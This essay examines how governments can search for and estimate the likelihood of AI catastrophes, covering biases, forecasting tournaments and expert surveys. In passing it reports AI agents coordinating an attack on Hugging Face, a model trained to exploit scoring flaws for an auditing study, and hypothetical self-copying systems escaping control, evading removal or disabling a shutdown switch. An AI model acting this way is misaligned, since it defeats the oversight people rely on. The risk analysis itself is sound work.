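OpenAI's hacking tests in 2026 accidentally led to a much more serious discovery. The tests did not score the agents' message board or division of labour, and the importance of these became clear only after the attack on Hugging Face.

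An open-ended test therefore needs readers who have time to think about results that puzzle them. It also provides evidence only about existing models, whereas a story or a game can be about a system that nobody has built.

### Was the search good enough?

Nobody can count the dangers that everyone has missed. Carpenter and colleagues exclude them from their calculation and warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident about what remains. Researchers still have ways to detect a poor search.

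Researchers can test methods of searching for dangers by hiding one and seeing whether the searchers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Three teams worked out the hidden aim. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data, did not. This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence about truly new dangers, because somebody had to think of the aim before hiding it.

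Two teams can also search separately and compare their lists to estimate how many dangers both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 20 dangers and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so they have probably missed about five.

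The method fails if the teams think alike. If 14 dangers appear on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 21, which is how many the teams have already found. The search then looks complete, perhaps only because both teams have read the same papers. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising wrote their lists of lessons separately, but they had been exchanging experiences for years, so agreement among them would prove little.

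Agreement between published scenario sets can mislead in the same way. In a preliminary comparison, Mengesha and colleagues judged that every scenario in their library could occur in at least two of the British government's five worlds. That shows the two sets are compatible, but both could have missed the same danger.

A third check is to keep a dated set of scenarios and compare it with later events. The British set came out less than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The summary of its "Take-Off" scenario includes AI systems that coordinate to pursue harmful goals, but those systems outperform human experts at nearly everything from 2029. OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack in 2026 with far less ability than the systems in the scenario. Such a comparison can show a team which of its assumptions to loosen, but only for dangers that have since occurred.

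None of these checks determines when to stop searching. Carpenter and colleagues would continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. But its value depends partly on the next catastrophe that nobody has imagined, so the agency would have to guess at what it is searching for. A more practical rule is to stop when several rounds by different kinds of people no longer change what anyone would prepare. If many stories about self-copying systems show that someone needs the power to make cloud companies delete them, officials can start establishing that power without waiting for another story. They will have to search again as AI changes. The five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), including "AI Disappoints" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", dated from 2023, and the office had rewritten them all by 2026.

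## How vivid scenarios distort judgement

Scenarios help officials think of dangers they would otherwise miss, but people tend to overestimate the likelihood of a danger described to them in detail and underestimate that of one nobody has described. An official who reads a vivid scenario about one AI catastrophe can therefore overestimate its likelihood and fail to account for others.

Both errors come partly from availability, a mental shortcut in which people judge an event likely if they can easily imagine or recall an example. The shortcut often works, because common events are usually easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people died from various causes.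 They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. A follow-up study of two American newspapers found about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, even though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The newspapers may have shaped their readers' beliefs or only reflected them.

People who wonder about an AI system escaping its developer can't look up a death rate, as they could for strokes, so they rely mostly on films, news reports and published scenarios.

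### A story can seem likelier than its ending

Adding a condition to a prediction cannot make it more probable. "An AI copies itself and a hospital closes" cannot be more likely than "a hospital closes", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. People who judge a combination more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment in which professional forecasters' estimates broke this rule. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14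 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high. Students made a similar mistake about floods. They gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 per cent to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

The added detail probably had this effect because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause occurred, and then don't lower the figure enough for the chance that it won't. To test whether the causal link mattered, they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be both over 55 and a heart attack victim than to be a heart attack victim. In another group, the question was about one man's heart attack and a second,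 unrelated man's age, so the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Only 29 per cent of that group made the error.

A good catastrophe scenario includes many causal links, which help an insurer estimate the loss but may also make the scenario too easy to believe.

The forecasters who read about Poland may have had good reason to give a higher estimate. No forecaster saw both questions, so this group had learned of a possible cause that the others may not have considered. In that case, the other group made the mistake, by failing to think of Poland. A scenario can therefore sometimes correct an estimate that was too low, and the Istanbul results cannot show which group came closer to the right answer. This defence doesn't apply to the students, who saw both statements about the heart attack side by side.

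### Dangers missing from the diagram

To work out how a system could fail, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram with a branch for each kind of cause. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students divided 100 failures among the branches. Other students did the same with a tree that left out three of the six main branches but kept "all other problems".

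If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all those failures to "other". They moved only a small part of them, as the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* show:

| Who judged | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
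| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The second-last column shows the total that people who saw the full tree gave to the removed branches and "other". The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Every mechanic knows about ignition faults, yet leaving them off the page was enough to make the mechanics neglect them, so this kind of neglect doesn't require the unfamiliarity that Schelling blamed for it. The instructions had also warned that the main categories probably didn't cover everything. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

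Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. The first was availability, since people may not think of a cause that isn't on the page. The second was ambiguity about where a cause belongs, which could lead someone to count a starter fault as a battery fault. The third was credibility, because people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad cause of the error and that ambiguity added to it.

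A government that lists five AI dangers and then "other" is likely to make the same mistake. It may do worse than the mechanics, who at least had experience of the faults left off the list.

### Six likely steps and fifty unlikely routes

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability from scenarios will think a disaster that follows a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Simple arithmetic shows how much they can overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

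Suppose a scenario has six steps:

1. A developer trains a very capable model.
2. The model acquires an aim that nobody intended.
3. Safety tests miss it.
4. The model copies itself to outside computers.
5. It earns enough money to keep running.
6. It defeats attempts to remove it.

If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

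A story made up of six likely steps can still be unlikely to come true. Its probability is also very sensitive to the probability of each step. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the story has a 53 per cent chance, but at 70 per cent a step this falls to 12 per cent.

Critics of AI catastrophe scenarios often examine each step separately for this reason. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) does so with two works from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this reading, both depend on a sequence in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and has aims that turn out to be lethal for people. If a prediction needs every step, doubt about any one of them lowers its probability.

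But 26 per cent is the probability of one story, and other stories could end in the same catastrophe. If the figures for the steps are right, the catastrophe is therefore at least 26 per cent likely. A critic who judges each step separately can also get a result that is too low. A model capable enough to hide its aim from safety tests is probably better than most at copying itself, so step 4 becomes more likely once step 3 has happened.

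Now suppose there are fifty different routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance. For example, a thief might steal a model's weights, or a company might connect a test to the internet by mistake. If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them occurs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 39 per cent. That is higher than the chance of the six-step story, yet an official who hears the routes one at a time could dismiss all fifty as far-fetched.

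Small risks also add up on the road. Slovic and colleagues put the chance of a disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000 for a single car journey, which makes a seat belt seem hardly worth the trouble. Over 50 years and about 40,000 journeys, the chance of at least one such injury is about 33 per cent.

The 39 per cent figure assumes that the routes are independent. The chance of at least one occurring would be 1 per cent if they always occurred together, and 50 per cent if no two could occur together. AI routes probably share some causes. Suppose that all fifty require a widely used model that resists being shut down. There is a 10 per cent chance that such a model exists, and if it does, each route has an independent 10 per cent chance of occurring. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 10 per cent. However, if the model exists, five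 routes will occur on average, and emergency teams that could cope with one might not cope with five.

When a disaster requires every safeguard to fail, shared causes of failure make it more likely. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The designers had counted on the systems not failing at the same time.

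The difference affects where money is best spent. With fifty independent routes, closing one lowers the total chance by only about half a percentage point. If all the routes need the same condition, preventing that condition closes all fifty.

Splitting a danger into more routes can raise the estimated total, just as it does when every outcome gets an equal probability, so a sceptic can fairly ask who counted the routes. In the fault-tree experiments, people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of car problems when the researchers presented them as two branches instead of one. A long list of AI dangers can therefore lead people to overestimate the total, while a short one can lead them to miss part of it.

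### When people ignore the probability

People who have an estimate of a risk's probability may still not use it. Montgomery and Nelson warn that frightening AI scenarios can cause what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. Those facing a 99 per cent chance would pay only a little more than those facing a 1 per cent chance. Probability made a much larger difference to how much students would pay to avoid losing $20.

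The students faced an imaginary shock, so the experiment is weak evidence about ministers. Montgomery and Nelson's political example is the American "one percent doctrine", which required officials to treat a threat as certain if there was a 1 per cent chance that it was real. They blame this kind of thinking for the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. If an attack would cost £10 billion, a 1 per cent chance of it gives an expected loss of £100 million. Officials who treat the attack as certain overestimate that expected loss a hundredfold.

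An official who spends more than £100 million isn't necessarily neglecting probability, because there may be good reasons to give extra weight to a catastrophe. A clearer test is what the official would spend if the chance were 1 in 10,000. If the amount is the same, the probability has played no part in the decision.

### Do exotic scenarios crowd out likelier harms?

Montgomery and Nelson complain that exotic scenarios crowd out ordinary ones. They rely on historical evidence from Nancy Kanwisher, who argued in 1989 that extreme scenarios had distorted American strategic priorities. Her estimate of how often RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack shows what planners wrote about, and the weapons on high alert suggest that this affected what the government did. This evidence doesn't show what the planners would have studied otherwise, or how much of the alert policy came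 from the scenarios rather than from fear of Soviet missiles.

Fiction can also affect spending. Montgomery and Nelson report that President Bill Clinton increased investment in biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. They also report that *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, helped make President Ronald Reagan determined to reduce nuclear dangers. Nuclear war was a real danger, and the film may have helped him take it as seriously as it deserved.

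People who make this complaint about AI do not always mean the same thing. Montgomery and Nelson consider an AI that seizes power the likelier danger, but that catastrophe has never happened either. In public debate, critics more often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harm or as beneficial. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. All groups were already more concerned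 about present harms than about catastrophe. In a University of Zurich article on the study, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

This is good evidence that a single frightening headline doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the story to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about work, relationships or mental health.

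*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's results that the claim of distraction is untrue. That goes too far, because the results measure public concern, not government budgets. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about jobs, but a department with ten AI specialists that assigns three of them to loss of control has seven left for everything else. Alarm could also persuade ministers to hire enough new specialists that work on other dangers loses no staff. To find out which happens, researchers would have to compare what governments spent on each danger before and after a scenario became prominent.

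### Remedies and how well they work

Montgomery and Nelson advise officials to commission diverse scenarios, including commonplace ones. They do not test this advice, and they warn that officials may still fix on one scenario and judge the others by it. The fault-tree results give the advice some indirect support, since people gave causes more weight when they saw them listed. The scenarios should differ in their causes as well as their endings. An official who has read about self-copying systems that close hospitals could also read one scenario in which the copies run out of money and another in which a faulty software update closes the same hospitals.

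Adding a category for "other" dangers is not enough. Every tree in the experiment had one, and people still gave it less than half the share it should have received. Naming the missing dangers helps more, and the names can be short. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch about equally important whether it had a brief label or a detailed list of causes. Officials could replace a single "other" category with several plain headings, such as "failures involving many AI systems", and keep a category for whatever remains. Since splitting a category can inflate its share, they should also try grouping the dangers differently to see whether the total changes.

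The best evidence is for judging likelihood separately from the story, before any formal method of collecting expert estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave students another version of the heart-attack question, which asked for percentages, and 65 per cent made the conjunction error. Small changes to the question reduced it:

| Change to the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
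| First estimate what percentage of the men are over 55 | 31% |
| Estimate how many of 100 men, instead of a percentage | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

Officials could do something similar with the self-copying system. Before reading the scenario, they would estimate how many of 100 countries like theirs would have a major hospital shutdown from any cause in the next five years. They would then estimate in how many an AI system would escape its developer's control, and finally in how many both would happen. The last number cannot be larger than either of the first two, and an official who has just written those down is more likely to notice if it is.

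The improvement may be smaller for AI than it was for heart attacks. The students could easily picture 100 men, some of them over 55. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a single fictional woman called Linda, even explaining the rule or asking people to bet on their answers helped much less. An AI catastrophe is also a single case, and nobody has seen 100 countries face one. But the extra questions take only a few minutes, and officials can answer them before reading the story.

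## How probabilities are assigned to events that have never happened

An official who must estimate how many of 100 countries will have an AI system escape its developer's control has no past cases to count. She can count similar cases, work out step by step how an escape would happen, or ask experts. All three methods depend on judgement about what is similar, which steps matter or who is an expert.

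### Similar cases and causal models

A reference class is a set of past cases in which the frequency of an event provides a first estimate of its probability in a new case. A motor insurer, for instance, looks at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that choosing the class always takes judgement, and that more unusual events require more of it. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its exit with failed negotiations, with countries leaving international agreements or with forced changes of currency.

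To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. AI's own record doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that a trend fitted to deaths from AI would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to the kind of AI that exists now.

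Smaller dangers can have closer precedents. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s, so an analyst studying an AI system that copies itself could count how many worms spread worldwide and how long people took to remove them. The analyst would then have to adjust these figures, because the AI system might rent a new server after losing one, which a worm cannot do.

A causal model breaks the route to an event into steps that are better understood than the event itself. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen, because small and large impacts come from the same physical process. Researchers can also estimate, partly from nuclear test data, how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests.

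Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to model each step from a hazard to the harm and estimate its probability. They suggest tools such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the probability of each step depends on the steps that lead to it. An analyst could use one to record that a model capable of deceiving its testers is also more likely to evade removal. They found that most published estimates only measure what models can do. A model's score on hacking exercises is only one input, since it doesn't show who would use the model, against whom or with what damage.

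Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also harder than it looks when nobody knows them to within a factor of ten. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and an analyst thinks the chance of each is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Her average for each step is 45.5 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 9.4 per cent. But the risk is 73 per cent if all three steps have the higher chance, and below 1 per cent in the other seven of the eight possible combinations.

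The analyst's average of 9.4 per cent hides her belief that the world is probably fairly safe but has a one-in-eight chance of being very dangerous. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead for this reason, and puts the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent. The analyst should still use her average to calculate an expected loss.

### What a clean record shows

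If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Years without a catastrophe are therefore evidence against a high p, and the evidence is much stronger when there are many of them. After a hundred such years, an analyst can doubt any p above about 3 per cent, because a higher risk would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago, and by the same test, four years without a catastrophe only allow an analyst to doubt a yearly risk above 53 per cent.

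Even that calculation assumes that p stays the same, but the systems have changed a great deal in four years. The absence of a catastrophe so far mainly shows that earlier systems, as people used them, were not extremely dangerous.

The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from history because only survivors can examine the record. Imagine 1,000 planets where the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and another 1,000 where it is 0.01 per cent. After a century, about 366 of the first group and 990 of the second still have inhabitants, and historians on all of them find no past extinction. Survivors could still lean towards thinking their planet is one of the safer ones, since nearly three times as many of them live on those planets, but only if their own existence counts as evidence. Philosophers have not settled whether it does.

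This problem affected a safety assessment of particle accelerators, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, or trigger a collapse of space. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their planet intact however dangerous the collisions were. They corrected the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), an American accelerator had by then been running for five years on the basis of the flawed assessment.

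Survivor effects matter only for events that would have left no one to record them. An AI disaster that killed a million people would leave about eight billion people to record it, so the fact that none has happened is ordinary evidence about the risk, though the record is short. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether an estimate predicts the observable frequency of smaller disasters.

### Forecasters and experts disagree

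Forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy once outcomes are known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this works badly for extreme risks because feedback comes so slowly, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions.

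Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of the same type, and later in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For more distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that the best way to do this is to think hard about the true answer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most participants put in dozens of hours. It treats the results as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe but does not assume that they are correct.

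The groups were far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI, which may explain why arguments about AI had so little effect.

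By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could ask which side had predicted better. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including these:

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
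| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | Higher than most expected | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

On these questions, the experts expected faster change in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

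People whose short-term forecasts were more accurate did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give no good reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent. They suggest that people on both sides underestimated how quickly AI would improve. But faster progress raises the chance of catastrophe only if more capable systems are also more dangerous, which is part of what the groups disagreed about.

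### What 272 experts believed in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Its three rounds ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage such as the global collapse of democracy.

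If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12 per cent, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

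These figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030. This is partly because the definitions of catastrophe differ. The tournament forecasts were for about 800 million deaths, while the experts' estimates also covered large financial losses. Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005. An expert who foresaw a large financial loss and one who foresaw a million deaths could both give 20 per cent, and the average would not show that they had different events in mind.

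The selection of experts probably raised the figures too. People could nominate themselves. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so some averages come from as few as 34 people. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may worry more about AI than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They describe their results as summaries of belief, not as frequencies.

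Combining the 18 risks as though they were independent would also be a mistake, because they overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. At 10 per cent each, independent risks would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the experts did not estimate this combined chance.

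### Correcting for a flawed argument

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The argument is either sound or not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

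The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is unsound, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

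The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that an argument fails, and may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals give. An influential analysis of the American accelerator had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

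Errors can enter at three levels:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- The model may omit something that matters. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion was about twice as large as their highest prediction.
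- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The possibility of a mistake in a safety argument makes extremely small probabilities hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger.

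The correction depends heavily on P(X|not-A), the term that usually has the least evidence behind it. If the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-million chance when the argument fails, the total in the example is two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. The chance can be that low because something may be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they think anyone who sets it very low should justify doing so.

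The formula changes moderate estimates less. An estimate of 10 per cent stays at about 10 per cent after a small allowance for error. But the formula lowers very high estimates. Someone might have an argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent, but allow a 20 per cent chance that the argument fails and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate should then be (0.99 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2), or about 81 per cent.

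A second, independent argument reduces the problem. Mangano's analysis of the collider combined three such arguments. Black holes made there should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, old dense stars would already have disappeared, unless the black holes grew too slowly to matter. An AI developer could likewise test a sandbox and arrange to cut the model's power from outside, though the power switch would add little if the model could disable it from inside the sandbox.

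### Leaving room for the unimagined

The formula deals with mistakes about a danger that someone has already described. To allow for outcomes missing from the list, an analyst can add a catch-all category, "something else", and give it a probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that copies of an escaped AI system will run out of money and stop, and a 40 per cent chance that they will survive until hosting companies delete them. These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for any other outcome. If she reserves 10 per cent for "something else" and shrinks the others in proportion, the probabilities become 54, 36 and 10 per cent.

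Without a catch-all, the analyst would need a way to revise her figures after discovering a new possibility, such as a criminal group that takes over the copies and pays their bills. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, when evidence rules out a possibility, the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. In Karni and Vierø's method, the probabilities of the old possibilities fall to make room for the new one but keep their ratio to each other. If the analyst gives the criminals 10 per cent, she divides the remaining 90 per cent in the old ratio of three to two, which again gives 54 and 36.

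The rule determines how to divide the 90 per cent, but not whether the new possibility should get 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that the ratio should always stay the same. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), they describe someone who sees their partner enter a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. This innocent explanation makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, even though the person was already aware of both possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule under the assumptions its supporters make, but not as a general requirement of rationality.

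The criminals raise the same difficulty. If someone else might pay the bills, the copies are less likely to run out of money, but hosting companies may be just as likely to delete them. The analyst could therefore reasonably take all 10 points from the first outcome, leaving 50, 40 and 10. There is no formula for this decision, so she has to think about what the discovery means.

The size of the catch-all is even harder to justify. The analyst could check how often earlier lists missed what later happened. If 3 of the last 20 serious AI incidents had been on nobody's list, 15 per cent would be a reasonable start. It would probably be better than intuition, since even the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment underestimated "all other problems". But that figure would measure only how often surprises occur, not how bad the next one will be. She also shouldn't automatically shrink the catch-all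 each time she moves a newly discovered danger out of it, because the surprise may mean that the list was less complete than she thought.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends them in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they argue that forecasters of AI extinction are guessing, because they have no suitable reference class and no reliable theory, and that a number makes the guess look like a measurement. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a panel's estimate of 3 per cent gives them little to examine.

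They also argue that nobody can tell which forecasters to trust on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, an evaluator using a standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better.

The number is so large because the two differ on only one event in a hundred. An evaluator who asked only about rare events could detect gross exaggeration much sooner. If a forecaster gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events, and her figures were right, the chance that none happened would be only 5 per cent. Such a test would still not show whether she exaggerates the danger from AI, so their main point holds in a weaker form.

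In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman replies that people who refuse to give a number still have one in mind. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she has a professional interest in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor use words such as "negligible", and she points out that people interpret these very differently. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that officials must work with rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

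Suppose a £10 million measure would certainly prevent a £20 billion loss. A government that rejects the measure because it considers the loss too unlikely is acting as though the probability were below 1 in 2,000. This supports Hickman's claim that a refusal can imply a probability, but it doesn't show that a panel's estimate is any better than the minister's hunch.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid choosing an estimate of the risk by favouring policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. That works for some measures, such as better computer security. But they also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That advice depends on their own judgement of the danger, and they lack a reference class for it just as the forecasters do.

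Writing numbers down also makes mistakes easier to find. Hickman gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a severe AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The inconsistency may be a slip, since Hickman calls the thousandfold increase tenfold. Nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible and an attack worrying.

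## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against likelier harms

A government that has rough probabilities for two dangers still has to decide which one to spend money on. Suppose the first danger is that criminals use AI to break into hospital computers, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening in any year and would cause a loss of £100 million. The second is that a self-copying AI system spreads across the internet, resists removal and shuts down hospitals, banks and power stations, causing a loss of £100 billion. This has never happened, and the government's advisers put its yearly chance somewhere between 0.01 and 2 per cent.

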